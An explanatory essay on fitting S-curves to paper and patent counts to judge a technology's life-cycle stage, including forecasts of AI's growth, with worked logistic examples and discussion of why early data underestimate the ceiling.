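# Can publication and patent counts tell us where AI sits on its growth curve?

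## S-curves and the question put to the counts

An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. A bacterial colony in a closed dish grows this way, and so does the share of households that own a popular new appliance. Forecasters have used S-curves since the early 1960s to judge how far along a technology is. In one version of the method, an analyst counts the scientific papers or patents on a technology year by year, fits an S-curve to the running total, and uses the fit to judge whether the technology is young, growing or close to its limit. This method is practical because databases hold dated records of papers and patents going back decades, whereas few technologies have one agreed measure of how good they are.

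Artificial intelligence is an obvious candidate for S-curve fitting, since its literature has grown enormously and people disagree about how much further the technology can go. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the running totals of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023 and of well-known AI systems built since 1950. For both, the fitted midpoint of the current wave was 2024, just past the end of the data. They concluded that AI was then developing at its fastest and that the current wave would fade around 2035 to 2040 unless some fundamental innovation arrived. From these counts of papers and systems, they also forecast what machines will be able to do, judging a "technological singularity", in which AI comprehensively surpasses humans and transforms society irreversibly, unlikely in the foreseeable future.

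Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) make a more recent and more cautious claim of this kind in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They treated every noun that recurs steadily in the abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers as an "idea", and counted how many ideas were in circulation each year. They then fitted a separate logistic curve, the most common kind of S-curve, to each period between breakthroughs. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number of active ideas eventually dropped below that ceiling. They already see the number starting to bend down for large language models, though they say the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim. Their conclusion is about the variety of ideas left for the next breakthrough, which is much closer to what they counted than a date for the end of the AI wave would be.

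### Growth that runs into a limit

The logistic curve comes from a simple assumption about growth. Take a quantity y that grows in proportion to its own size, as bacteria do when every cell keeps dividing at the same pace. Write y' for the speed at which y is growing and k for the growth rate. Then y' = k·y, and the solution is an exponential curve, which never stops rising. In a closed dish, however, the sugar runs out. The easiest way to put that into the equation is to multiply by the fraction of the limit that remains unused:

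y' = k · y · (1 − y/L)

Here L is the ceiling, where the curve flattens out. While y is much smaller than L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop.

Solving the equation takes a few lines. Moving everything that involves y to one side and integrating gives ln(y / (L − y)) = k·t + c, where c is a constant. Let t0 be the moment when y reaches half the ceiling. At that moment y and L − y are equal, the logarithm is zero, and so c must be −k·t0. Rearranging gives the usual formula:

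y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

The moment t0 is also the inflection point, when y grows fastest in absolute terms. This is because the product y·(1 − y/L) in the original equation is zero at y = 0 and y = L, and largest halfway between them. At t0, y grows at a rate of k·L/4.

Suppose a field's literature has a ceiling of 1,000 papers, a growth rate of 0.5 per year and an inflection point in year 10.

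| Year | Papers to date | New papers per year | Growth as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 47 | 23 | 48% |
| 8 | 269 | 98 | 37% |
| 10 | 500 | 125 | 25% |
| 12 | 731 | 98 | 13% |
| 16 | 953 | 23 | 2% |
| 20 | 993 | 3 | 0.3% |

At first, the total doubles about every 1.4 years and the ceiling has little effect. Percentage growth starts falling immediately, but only from 50 to 48 percent over the first four years, a change that ordinary noise in yearly counts would hide. The number of new papers per year rises until year 10, then falls along the same curve in reverse.

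A claim that a cumulative count has reached its inflection point implies that the annual count has peaked. If the curve is logistic, it also implies that as many papers are still to come as have already been published. Jin and colleagues accordingly expect the total number of well-known AI systems in 2040 to be about twice the 2023 figure.

The logistic curve belongs to a larger family. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) write the general equation as y' = k·H(y)·y, where H is any "damping" term that falls from 1 to 0 as y climbs towards the ceiling. In the logistic case H is a straight line. It need not be one for a technology, and other choices of H give curves that rise identically at first and then flatten at different heights or speeds.

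Forecasters mostly choose the logistic curve. Kucharavy and De Guio (2009), in *Logistic Substitution Model and Technological Forecasting*, prefer it because its three parameters are easy to interpret and estimate. They report that empirical studies have found the S shape in thousands of growth and diffusion processes. The biologist Raymond Pearl used the logistic widely to model populations, including human ones, long before forecasters applied it to technology. According to *Application of S-Shaped Curves*, it has stayed popular despite much criticism and its failure in long-term forecasting.

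### Performance, adoption and publication

The "S-curve" of a technology can mean any of three graphs, which plot different quantities and flatten for different reasons.

Richard Foster, a management consultant, popularised the S-curve, a graph of performance against research effort, in the 1980s. Early work yields little because researchers are still learning and many attempts fail. Progress speeds up once they settle on an approach, then slows as that approach nears a physical limit. A standard example is phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used to make soft plastics, which manufacturers once produced from naphthalene. In *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture at MIT's business school, Murray (2008) recounts that scientists at several companies steadily improved the process with about 100 man-years of work between 1940 and 1958. Another 70 man-years up to 1972 achieved only limited progress.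 Orthoxylene, a different raw material, had its own curve with a higher limit. It could give 1.4 pounds of product per pound, compared with 1.2 for naphthalene.

Murray tells students that the S-curve is "not a magic forecasting tool". One reason is that the curve's shape can depend on whether the horizontal axis shows time or effort. Between 1970 and 1989 the density of data on computer disk drives rose by a steady 34 percent a year, with no sign of an S-curve. Clayton Christensen, who studied the industry, plotted the same data against engineering effort and found that each unit of effort produced more improvement over time. Textbooks often pass over this difference. The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve* labels the horizontal axis "effort" but says that effort could be time. The two are interchangeable only when effort per year stays constant, and in AI it clearly has not.

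Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) made famous a separate graph, which plots adoption against time. Its vertical axis shows how many people or firms use the technology, and its ceiling is the number who ever will. Dearing, in *Diffusion of innovations*, attributes the steep middle to informal opinion leaders who try an innovation and talk about it. Adoption slows when few non-adopters remain. Dearing also says that adoption more commonly doesn't follow an S-curve, because influential people ignore or reject the innovation and adoption stays flat or falls.

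The graph at issue for AI plots papers or patents against time. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) traces it to adoption research. Frank Bass modelled the spread of new products as a growth curve in 1969, and others later applied that form to patents. In 1999, Birgitte Andersen fitted logistic curves to cumulative patent totals for each technology group, explicitly looking for S shapes.

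Growth on an S-curve slows as it approaches a limit. Bacteria run out of sugar, Foster's chemists reach the physical limits of a process, and Rogers's innovations run out of people who have not yet adopted them. Anyone using paper counts to measure a field's progress hopes that the limit is the number of discoveries still to be made, but it could as easily be researchers, grants, reviewers' time, or a company's interest in patenting. Fitting a curve to publication counts gives an estimate of the ceiling but does not identify the constraint behind it.

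Writers on forecasting do conflate these graphs. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) draws a single S-curve with technological performance on the vertical axis, and gives the adoption rate and the number of news articles as examples of performance indicators. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits S-curves to a measure of performance, the time horizons estimated by the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI model completes half the time. New test results can support or refute a forecast of time horizons, but a count of papers cannot.

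Solar cells show how far apart the three can be. Physics limits the efficiency of an ordinary silicon cell to a little over 29 percent, and the best laboratory cells had reached about 25 percent by the end of the 1990s. Performance was already near its limit, but adoption had barely begun. WIPO (2017), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes demand for solar systems as growing exponentially from 2000, with 34 percent more new capacity installed in 2016 than the year before.

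Patents give two more readings, depending on which filings are counted. According to the European Patent Office's *Inventions for photovoltaics increased more than seventeen-fold in three decades*, international patent families (inventions whose owners sought protection in several countries, each counted once) have declined since 2012. Over much the same period, filings in China rose nearly six-fold. An analyst who fitted an S-curve to the international families in 2016 would have concluded that the technology was past its midpoint, even though installations were booming.

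### From a count to a forecast

To get from a tally of papers to a statement about a technology's future, a forecaster has to accept three claims:

1. The counts follow an S-curve.
2. The data available now are enough to estimate that curve's ceiling.
3. The position of the counts on the curve shows how much progress in the technology remains.

Any one of these three claims can be false while the other two are true, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. For example, an excellent fit to past counts supports only the claim that the counts have followed an S-curve so far.

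Even that claim can go wrong, because growth often comes in several pulses. Kucharavy and De Guio describe the running total of American nuclear weapons tests, which a single logistic curve fits poorly and a sum of two fits well. The first pulse had its midpoint in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the second in 1983. Anyone who mistook the first pulse for the complete curve would have expected testing to tail off just as a new round began. Jin and colleagues allow for several pulses by using three overlapping logistic curves for AI systems since 1950, and their forecast of a fading wave holds only if no theoretical breakthrough starts a fourth. That condition is fair, but it makes the forecast depend largely on whether such a breakthrough is coming, which the fitted curves can't be used to predict.

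Sandberg and colleagues point out that data from the early part of a curve carry a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point. Even if a field's papers really follow a logistic curve, a forecaster in year 4 of the table above would have almost nothing to distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 5,000. The fitted midpoints for AI lie beyond the last year of data, so the conclusion about AI depends heavily on this point about early data.

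Writers most often fail to comment on the step from counts to remaining progress. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023) sorts groups of patents into life-cycle stages by the share of the fitted ceiling their patent count has reached, and describes a technology above 90 percent as "approaching its natural limits". That evidence shows only that the number of patents is approaching a limit.

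The same fall in a count can support opposite forecasts. Axios (2019) reported that analysts at the International Energy Agency and the OECD had found a steep decline in climate technology patents since 2011–2012, with no such drop in health or information technology. The analysts thought the decline might be partly due to the technologies maturing, which leaves less reason to patent. They also called it a stark warning, because cheap wind and solar power grew out of research done decades earlier and a gap in research now could slow later progress.

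There is still a reasonable case for the link. Researchers tend to move towards topics where results come easily and leave when results become scarce, so falling output could reflect falling opportunity. Checking whether it does in a given field requires direct measurements of the technology. Jin and colleagues treat the slope of their fitted curve as both the speed of AI's development and its "heat", but either can continue after the other has declined. A topic may go out of fashion among authors while engineers keep improving the product, as happened with solar cells, judging by international patent families. Activity may also continue after improvement has stopped. A running total of the work on naphthalene, for example, would have kept climbing after 1958, through another 70 man-years in which the process hardly improved.

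## How counts are turned into a life-cycle stage

In *The development status and future trends of lubricant additives technology*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) collected 77,701 patents on lubricant additives, which are chemicals mixed into oil to reduce wear or prevent rust. They fitted a logistic curve to the running total and concluded that the technology entered its mature stage in 2016 and would start to decline in 2049. To arrive at dates like these, an analyst has to decide which documents belong to the field, which database to search, what date to give each document, and whether to count documents or inventions. The analyst also has to choose a curve and decide where on it one stage ends and the next begins. Few of these decisions have a single right answer, and several can change the resulting stage.

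### What to count

The simplest way to define a field is by keyword. Intepe and Koc (2012), in *The Use of S Curves in Technology Forecasting*, searched Espacenet, the European Patent Office's free database, for "3D TV" and used the patents it returned for 1969 to 2011. The number of patents found depends heavily on where the keywords must appear. Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, searched only titles and found 11 American patents on laser cladding, a method of coating metal. An earlier team found 580 by searching beyond titles and including European and Japanese records.

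Patent offices also sort patents into classes, so an analyst can search by class as well as by word. In *Cellulose processing using ionic liquids*, Vieira, da Silva and colleagues (2024) studied a group of salts that dissolve cellulose. The phrase "ionic liquid" alone matched more than 10,000 patents. Requiring the word "cellulose" and the class for cellulose-like compounds cut that to 252, and the same search in a commercial database, Orbit, returned 277. In *Patent-Based Technology Life Cycle Analysis*, Madvar, Khosropour and colleagues (2016) studied the injection of carbon dioxide into oil fields. They interviewed experts to get keywords, used those to find the relevant classes, and found 1,235 patents filed between 1937 and 2014.

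A newer option is to train a classifier on documents that people have labelled as inside or outside the field, then use it to sort the rest. It can find relevant documents that use none of the expected words, but its results depend on how the labellers defined the field.

A search that misses the same share of documents every year does not change the estimated stage. If a keyword finds half of the patents each year, the count and the fitted ceiling both halve, so the share of the ceiling reached stays the same. But the estimate can be wrong if coverage changes over time. When a field acquires a new name, a keyword count for that name will rise sharply as authors adopt it, whatever is happening to the research. Database coverage also changes. Järvenpää and colleagues point out that some of the growth in the Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles, comes from adding journals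 it did not previously cover.

A patent also has several dates. The priority date is the day of the first filing anywhere. Publication usually follows about 18 months later, and any grant comes later still. The choice of date can shift a series by years. In a study of controlled drug release that the VP Institute summarises, the patent data start in 1962 by priority year but in 1970 by publication year. Priority dates are closest to the invention itself, but counts for the latest years will look low because offices have not yet published those filings. Grant dates avoid most of that problem but lag the research.

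An invention protected in three countries produces three patent documents, and counting patent families instead removes the duplicates. As with incomplete searches, duplicates affect the estimated stage only if the average number of filings per invention changes over time, as it did in the solar industry when international families fell while filings in China rose.

### Adding up the years and fitting the curve

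Annual counts for a small field fluctuate a lot, so most analysts fit the curve to a running total, which is smoother. Andersen (1999) argued in *The hunt for S-shaped growth paths in technological innovation* that the total can also serve as a proxy for innovation more broadly. A patent is direct evidence only of an invention, but in Andersen's view, patents keep accumulating in an area only if people are applying the inventions.

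Andersen, however, used a weighted total, in which each patent lost a thirtieth of its original weight every year. A patent granted in 1890 counted for 1/30 in the 1919 total, while one granted in 1919 counted in full. If a field produces 100 patents a year indefinitely, its simple total rises without end, but Andersen's total levels off at 1,550. Andersen's total can therefore plateau while patenting continues at a steady rate, whereas a simple total plateaus only when patenting has nearly stopped.

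Software fits the curve by adjusting the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint until the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and each year's data is as small as possible. Wang and colleagues used Loglet Lab, a program from Rockefeller University. *Urgent needs for second life using and recycling design* also applies it to publications on electric-car batteries. For lubricant additives, Loglet Lab gave a ceiling of 128,420 patents, a midpoint in 2015, and a "growth time" of 62.4 years. Growth time is the time a logistic curve takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. It equals ln(81)/k, so the growth rate k was about 0.07 per year.

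The fit had an R² of 0.999, meaning that the curve accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation in the data. This is much weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues suggest when they say it "fully proves the reliability and accuracy" of their model. A running total can only go up, and each year's figure contains all the earlier ones, so almost any smooth rising curve with a few adjustable parameters will fit it closely. Vieira and colleagues fitted six S-shaped formulas to their cellulose patents, and five had an R² above 0.99.

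### From the ceiling to the stage

The last step is to divide the count to date by the fitted ceiling. By a common convention, a technology is emerging below 10 percent, growing from 10 to 50, mature from 50 to 90, and saturated above 90.

Suppose a technology has 3,000 patents so far. If the fitted ceiling is 10,000, the technology has reached 30 percent of that and is in its growth stage. If the fitted ceiling is 4,000, it has reached 75 percent and is mature. Any ceiling between 6,000 and 30,000 puts the technology in the growth stage, and any ceiling between about 3,300 and 6,000 puts it in the mature stage. The label can therefore be no more reliable than the estimate of the ceiling.

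Analysts also disagree about the cut-off points. Van den Oord and van Witteloostuijn (2018), in *A multi-level model of emerging technology*, list 16, 84 and 99 percent as the usual ones. The first two correspond to one standard deviation below and above the mean of a bell curve. The table applies both conventions to the same 3,000 patents.

| Fitted ceiling | Share reached | Stage with cut-offs at 10, 50 and 90% | Stage with cut-offs at 16, 84 and 99% |
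|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 94% | Saturation | Maturity |
| 4,000 | 75% | Maturity | Growth |
| 10,000 | 30% | Growth | Growth |
| 40,000 | 7.5% | Emerging | Emerging |

Lubricant additives are at different stages under the two conventions. Wang and colleagues call the technology mature because its 77,701 patents are 61 percent of the fitted ceiling, which is past the midpoint. Under van den Oord and van Witteloostuijn's cut-offs, it would remain in its growth stage until the late 2030s.

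No theory settles which convention is right. Levinson (2026), in *The 'b's' Knees*, worked through several rules for finding the "knees" of a logistic curve, the points where fast growth starts and ends. All of them put the knees at t0 ± c/k and differ only in the constant c, so choosing a rule is the same as choosing a pair of percentages, even when the rule looks more principled than a round number. One rule draws a straight line along the steepest part of the curve and marks where it meets the floor and the ceiling, which gives 12 and 88 percent. Another finds where the curve's third derivative is zero, which is where growth is speeding up or slowing down most sharply, and gives 21 and 79 percent. For lubricant additives, the period of fast growth would last 62 years with cut-offs at 10 and 90 percent and 37 years with the third-derivative rule. Levinson asks authors to state their convention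 so that readers do not mistake a difference in cut-offs for a disagreement about the technology.

The stage names also cause confusion because they come from management writing, where they describe a technology's role in business. Under the definitions that Madvar and colleagues take from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, an emerging technology has little effect on competition and appears in few products, while a saturated one no longer gives anyone an advantage. A patent share does not measure a technology's effect on competition or its use in products. Wang and colleagues' use of "decline" is also a problem. They expect annual applications to start falling after 2049, but on a logistic curve with its midpoint in 2015, the annual count starts falling in 2015.

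Stage labels can affect investment decisions. *Forecasting technology success based on patent data* (Altuntas, Dereli and Kusiak, 2015) discards any technology outside its growth stage, then ranks the rest by citations per patent and by the number of patent classes they cover. Using patents retrieved in November 2012, it ranked the personal digital assistant first, although smartphones were already replacing these handheld organisers.

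### Other curves

The logistic curve's main rival is the Gompertz curve:

y(t) = L · exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

The Gompertz curve's percentage growth falls by the same proportion every year from the start, whereas a logistic curve starts with almost constant percentage growth. The Gompertz curve also reaches its inflection point earlier, at L/e, or about 37 percent of the ceiling. It then takes 2.7 times as long to get from the inflection point to 90 percent as it took to get from 10 percent to the inflection point, while on a logistic curve the two periods are equal.

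The third common curve is the one Frank Bass designed for new products. Let M be the number of eventual buyers and N the number so far. Then

N' = (p + q · N/M) · (M − N)

Here p is the tendency to buy without prompting from others, and q is the extra tendency that comes from seeing others buy. If p is zero, the equation is logistic, with q as the growth rate. If p is above zero, sales can start with no earlier buyers, which a logistic curve does not allow, and they peak a little before half of the eventual buyers have bought.

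Suppose a field's annual count has just peaked, and its running total stands at 3,000. The choice of curve then determines the ceiling:

| Curve | Share of the ceiling at the peak | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50% | 6,000 |
| Bass, with q ten times p | 45% | about 6,700 |
| Gompertz | 37% | about 8,150 |

Analysts often give only a brief reason for their choice of curve. Wang and colleagues prefer the logistic curve because it suits cases where growth depends both on what has already happened and on what remains. The Gompertz curve has that property too, since its growth rate is k·y·ln(L/y), where y is the level reached so far and L is the upper limit.

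Some researchers keep the logistic formula but fit it to a different quantity. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the number of papers to date. It marks a technology as "established" at the point where the growth of the logarithm slows most sharply. By Levinson's algebra, that point is at 79 percent of the ceiling, but here the ceiling is also a logarithm. For a field heading for 10,000 papers, 79 percent of the logarithm corresponds to only about 1,430 papers, or 14 percent of the eventual total. A field classed as established under this method could therefore have barely entered its growth stage under the ordinary one. Three technologies did not yield a logistic fit, and the study sensibly treats them as still in the early, exponential phase instead of forcing a ceiling on them.

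Van den Oord and van Witteloostuijn argue that all these curves work well only when the ceiling is already more or less known or when similar technologies offer a reliable estimate of it. One response is to use the curve of a similar technology. Daim and Suntharasaj (2009), in *Technology diffusion*, forecast how quickly American retailers would adopt scanners for radio-frequency tags, which had too short a history to fit a curve to. They based the forecast on the adoption of barcode scanners and estimated that retailers would take at least seven or eight years to adopt the new technology at the checkout.

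Borrowing from an older technology's growth curve works better for forecasting adoption than for forecasting publication. A forecaster can count the shops that might buy a scanner and use that number as the ceiling, so only the speed of growth has to come from the older technology. No one can count the papers a field has yet to produce, so the ceiling would also have to come from the older field. The forecast would then depend on the two fields ending up about the same size.

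### Reading the stage without a ceiling

Gao, Porter and colleagues (2013), in *Technology life cycle analysis method based on patent documents*, do not use a ceiling. They consider a count of applications alone too crude, so they describe a technology by a set of patent indicators. They calculate the same indicators for older technologies whose stages they take as known, then use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the known case most similar to the new one and copies its label. They worked with cathode ray tubes, flat liquid-crystal displays and nano-biosensors.

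This method avoids having to estimate how many patents on nano-biosensors there will eventually be, but someone must decide when older technologies such as the cathode ray tube were growing and when they were mature, then assume that a new technology will leave the same traces in the patent record. *Stochastic technology life cycle analysis using multiple patent indicators* removes the need for labelled examples by using a hidden Markov model, a statistical technique that treats the stages as unseen states and infers them from the indicators each state tends to produce. It uses seven indicators to calculate a probability for each stage, which shows uncertainty that a single label would hide. Hou, Tang and Zhang (2024) object that these methods do not control the order in which stages appear.

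Extra indicators can also help explain a rise in the count. *Deeper into innovation forecasting (2015)* adds the number of different authors, the use of new vocabulary, and citation patterns, because yearly publication counts do not show what is driving them. Analysts can then test competing explanations of how a field emerged. For example, the number of authors can help show whether a doubling in papers came from the same few people or from newcomers.

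Another approach looks at where documents appear. As Järvenpää and colleagues recount, Watts and Porter proposed in 1997 that basic research appears in science journals, applied research in engineering publications, development in patents, and application in newspapers. In a clean case, a topic should rise and then decline in science journals, and later do the same in engineering publications and then in the other sources. An analyst who saw science papers falling while patents rose would conclude that the technology had left the laboratory but was not yet in wide use.

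The weak point is the assumption that innovation moves in a fixed order from science to product. Järvenpää and colleagues looked for the first appearance of three technologies in each kind of source, and only laser cladding followed the expected order. They conclude that the order may hold for technologies that grow out of science, but that analysts can establish it only afterward. Their test was fairly rough, since the first mention in a title depends on what people were calling the technology at the time. Still, a method that works only for some technologies isn't much use for forecasting if nobody can tell in advance which ones they are.

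### Why analysts keep using counts

Despite these difficulties, counting has advantages. Altuntas and colleagues note that most patent databases are free and open to the public. A single researcher can study a technology in a few days, without access to company laboratories or confidential sales figures. Patent records also cover long periods. Andersen used all patents granted in the United States between 1890 and 1990, divided into 56 technological groups. The patent office reclassifies old patents whenever it changes its system, so the categories stay consistent throughout. Few performance measures cover even a fraction of that period, and fewer still allow comparisons between technologies as different as explosives and office equipment.

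The economist Zvi Griliches warned that patent statistics could be a "mirage", but he also defended them. According to Järvenpää and colleagues, he argued that no other data source comes close to patents in quantity, accessibility and detail.

The analyst chooses the search terms, the curve and the cut-offs, so Madvar and colleagues go too far when they add that the method is free of subjectivity. But when an analyst publishes the search query and fitted curve, others can rerun the query and test whether the conclusion holds with a different curve, which they can't do with an expert's opinion that a technology is mature. They can also check the curve's predictions against later data. Wang and colleagues' curve, for example, implies that the number of new lubricant patents will keep falling each year, which anyone with access to the same database can check.

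## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Analysts usually want to label a technology's life-cycle stage while the technology is young, which is when its ceiling is hardest to estimate. To show why, the table compares two logistic curves that both start at 10 items and grow at a rate of 0.3 a year, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000. The last column repeats the curve with the higher ceiling at a slightly lower growth rate.

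| Year | Ceiling 1,000, k = 0.3 | Ceiling 10,000, k = 0.3 | Ceiling 10,000, k = 0.284 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 43 | 45 | 41 |
| 10 | 169 | 197 | 168 |
| 15 | 476 | 827 | 662 |
| 20 | 803 | 2,877 | 2,267 |
| 25 | 948 | 6,441 | 5,482 |

After five years, the two curves with the same growth rate are about 3 percent apart, and counts of papers or patents often vary by more than that for no known reason. By year 10 the gap is 17 percent, which analysts might be able to detect if they knew the growth rate. But they have to estimate the rate from the same ten years of data, and lowering the larger curve's rate from 0.3 to 0.284 brings that curve to within about 5 percent of the smaller one in each of those years. The data therefore fit both a technology that has reached 17 percent of its ceiling by year 10 and one that has reached less than 2 percent. Under the common cut-offs,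 the first is growing and the second is still emerging.

Choosing the wrong ceiling affects short-range forecasts much less. For year 11, the first and last columns would give 215 and 223, so an analyst who picked the wrong ceiling would still be nearly right. For year 20, the two forecasts differ almost threefold. This is one reason forecasting before a peak sometimes works. The University of Cambridge reports that a study co-authored by the econometrician Andrew Harvey produced good forecasts of epidemics before new cases or deaths had peaked. A hospital can use such a forecast to plan for next month, but a life-cycle stage depends on where the curve eventually levels off.

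### What the early points determine

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the available data could, even in principle, fix its value. The logistic formula shows why the ceiling is so nearly unidentifiable at the start. Long before the inflection point, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula reduces to

y(t) ≈ L · exp(k(t − t0)) = C · exp(k·t), where C = L · exp(−k·t0)

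The logistic curve has three parameters, but this early stretch depends on only two numbers, C and k. Any ceiling gives nearly the same early curve if the inflection point moves to keep C the same. If the ceiling doubles, for example, the inflection point has to come ln(2)/k later, which is 2.3 years at a growth rate of 0.3.

The ceiling affects even early data, because percentage growth starts to fall immediately. If we knew that the curve was logistic, we could calculate the ceiling from three exact readings. The smaller curve's exact values at years 0, 5 and 10 are 10, 43.3 and 168.7, which give the correct ceiling of 1,000. But if the year-5 reading is 5 percent too high, the result drops to about 570. If it is 5 percent too low, the result rises to about 27,000. At 6 percent too low, the three readings grow faster than an exponential, and no ceiling fits them.

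More readings help average out such errors, but only so far. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) worked through an example and concluded that a fit to points left of the inflection point may fail completely or give very wide error estimates. Cook recommends a few points spread along the whole curve over many at one end, but a forecaster can't follow this advice because the later points lie in the future.

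All this assumes the curve is logistic. The damping term H is close to 1 early on, whatever its form, so early data carry hardly any information about it. Sandberg and colleagues show that some families of S-curves are indistinguishable below half the ceiling, even with perfect data.

Suppose that the literature of a field follows the smaller logistic curve exactly until it reaches 500 papers. Its proportional growth rate could then keep falling along the same straight line, in which case the total levels off at 1,000. Or the growth rate could fall more slowly from that point on, perhaps because a new group of researchers joins the field, and reach zero only at 3,000. No statistical method can tell these two cases apart at 500 papers, because the data up to then are identical. The second pulse of American nuclear tests is a real case of roughly this kind.

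### Why the estimates tend to come out low

Early data leave the ceiling uncertain, and they also tend to make forecasters underestimate it. Sandberg and colleagues report that fitted inflection points cluster near the present, whenever the fit is made, and that early estimates of the ceiling cluster near twice the current level. These findings are equivalent for a logistic curve, which has its inflection point at half the ceiling. A few weak years at the end of a series look like the start of a slowdown, so the fit puts the midpoint there. Jin and colleagues' fitted midpoints for AI, both just past the end of the data, are consistent with this effect, although a real midpoint could also be there.

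Sandberg and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which they took five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, fitted a logistic to them, and repeated this 500 times. The estimated ceiling was 0.88. When they fixed the growth rate at its true value, the estimate was 1.04. The improvement fits the trade-off in the table above, where a small error in k offset a tenfold error in the ceiling. Debecker and Modis (2021), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, also describe a negative correlation between the ceiling of a fitted logistic and its slope.

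In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) ran a much larger simulation. It started from a known logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 and a growth rate of 0.3, the same as the larger curve in the table. Wagenvoort added random noise of roughly 10 percent in the early years, kept 50 annual readings, hid everything after a chosen cut-off, and estimated the curve from the rest. The simulation repeated this 10,000 times for each cut-off, from 1 percent to 95 percent of the ceiling.

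With the cut-off at 5 percent, when the count stood at 500, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 4,000. The middle half of the estimates ran from 2,000 to 5,500, well short of the true ceiling of 10,000. The median estimate of the inflection point was about three years too early. This matches the formula for C, in which lowering the ceiling to 0.4 of its true value makes the inflection point ln(2.5)/0.3 years earlier. A forecast made this way followed the true curve until about 20 percent of the true ceiling and then fell below it. But the median estimate of the growth rate was within 1 percent of the true value at every cut-off.

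The low bias lasted until 30 to 40 percent of the curve was visible, and taking more early readings did not remove it. With 100 readings instead of 50, all below 5 percent of the ceiling, the estimates were less scattered, but the data still could not determine the ceiling. Fifty readings that reached 20 percent of the ceiling provided information that no number of earlier readings could.

Those results came from the estimation method that matched the simulated noise. Wagenvoort also tried the more usual least-squares fit to the raw counts. At the 5 percent cut-off, its median estimate was closer to the true ceiling, at about 7,000. But the middle half of the estimates ran from 2,000 to 200,000, so a quarter of all the estimates were at least twenty times too high.

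Wagenvoort's median of 4,000 is eight times the level at the cut-off, so Sandberg and colleagues' factor of two is only a tendency. The results probably differ because the fits had different amounts of data, and 50 readings with moderate noise locate the bend better than five. The size of the bias also depends on the noise. When Wagenvoort kept the errors small and strictly proportional to the level, the estimates were nearly unbiased even at early cut-offs, but real publication counts rarely have such small, regular errors.

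Marketing researchers had met the same problem earlier, in the Bass curve for new products. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that published estimates of the number of eventual buyers were suspiciously often close to the number who had already bought by the last year of data. They re-estimated the model for twelve innovations while adding later observations. On average, when the number of buyers so far rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent and the estimate of q, the tendency to copy other buyers, fell by about 10 percent.

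A model that leaves out population growth or price cuts would also make the estimated ceiling drift, so drift alone does not show that the estimation is at fault. Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore generated artificial data from a true Bass curve, so that the model was correct by construction. The estimates drifted by about the same amount. In conditions like those of real marketing studies, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low and q 30 percent too high. They attributed this to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data are not rich enough for the number of parameters. When they fitted more flexible models to six innovations, the drift got worse because the same limited data had to determine more parameters.

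Early estimates of the ceiling can also be too high. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, generated data from curves that were more or less skewed than the Bass curve. When the true curve had a longer right tail, the estimated ceiling fell as they added data, so the early estimates had been too high. When the skew went the other way, the estimated ceiling rose. Their results with real data agreed. Fits tend to come out low, but an analyst can't correct them just by adding a margin, because the right correction depends on the shape of the part of the curve not yet observed.

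### Correcting for the bias

Wagenvoort's thesis does offer a correction, which exploits the fact that early data give good estimates of the growth rate and the noise. It works like this:

1. Fit the curve as usual and keep the estimated growth rate and noise level.
2. Use them to generate thousands of artificial series with a known ceiling, cut off at many different stages, and fit each of these too.
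3. Find the stage at which the artificial fits put the inflection point as far from the last reading as the real fit does.
4. Divide the real estimate of the ceiling by the average ratio of fitted to true ceiling at that stage.

For example, if the artificial fits at the matching stage recover only 40 percent of the true ceiling, the correction raises a real estimate of 4,000 to 10,000. In the simulations, this correction brought the median at the 5 percent cut-off to about the right value, but the middle half of the corrected estimates still ran from 6,000 to 12,500.

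The procedure depends on the real data following the assumed curve, with the assumed kind of noise. With twice the noise, the median corrected estimates from the first 5 percent of the curve were only 30 to 80 percent of the true ceiling. Wagenvoort applied the correction to solar power and electric cars. The noise there was roughly four to five times the level in the main simulation, and the car data covered only 15 years. The corrected solar curve reaches about 9,000 gigawatts by 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024. Wagenvoort treats such figures as illustrations of the method, which seems right given the noise.

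### The dispute over the midpoint

Marinakis and Walsh take the strictest position. According to Theodore Modis, they argued in 2021 that no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint should be trusted. Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, is the best-known defender of logistic forecasting. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he estimated that he had made 15,000 to 20,000 fits over 22 years.

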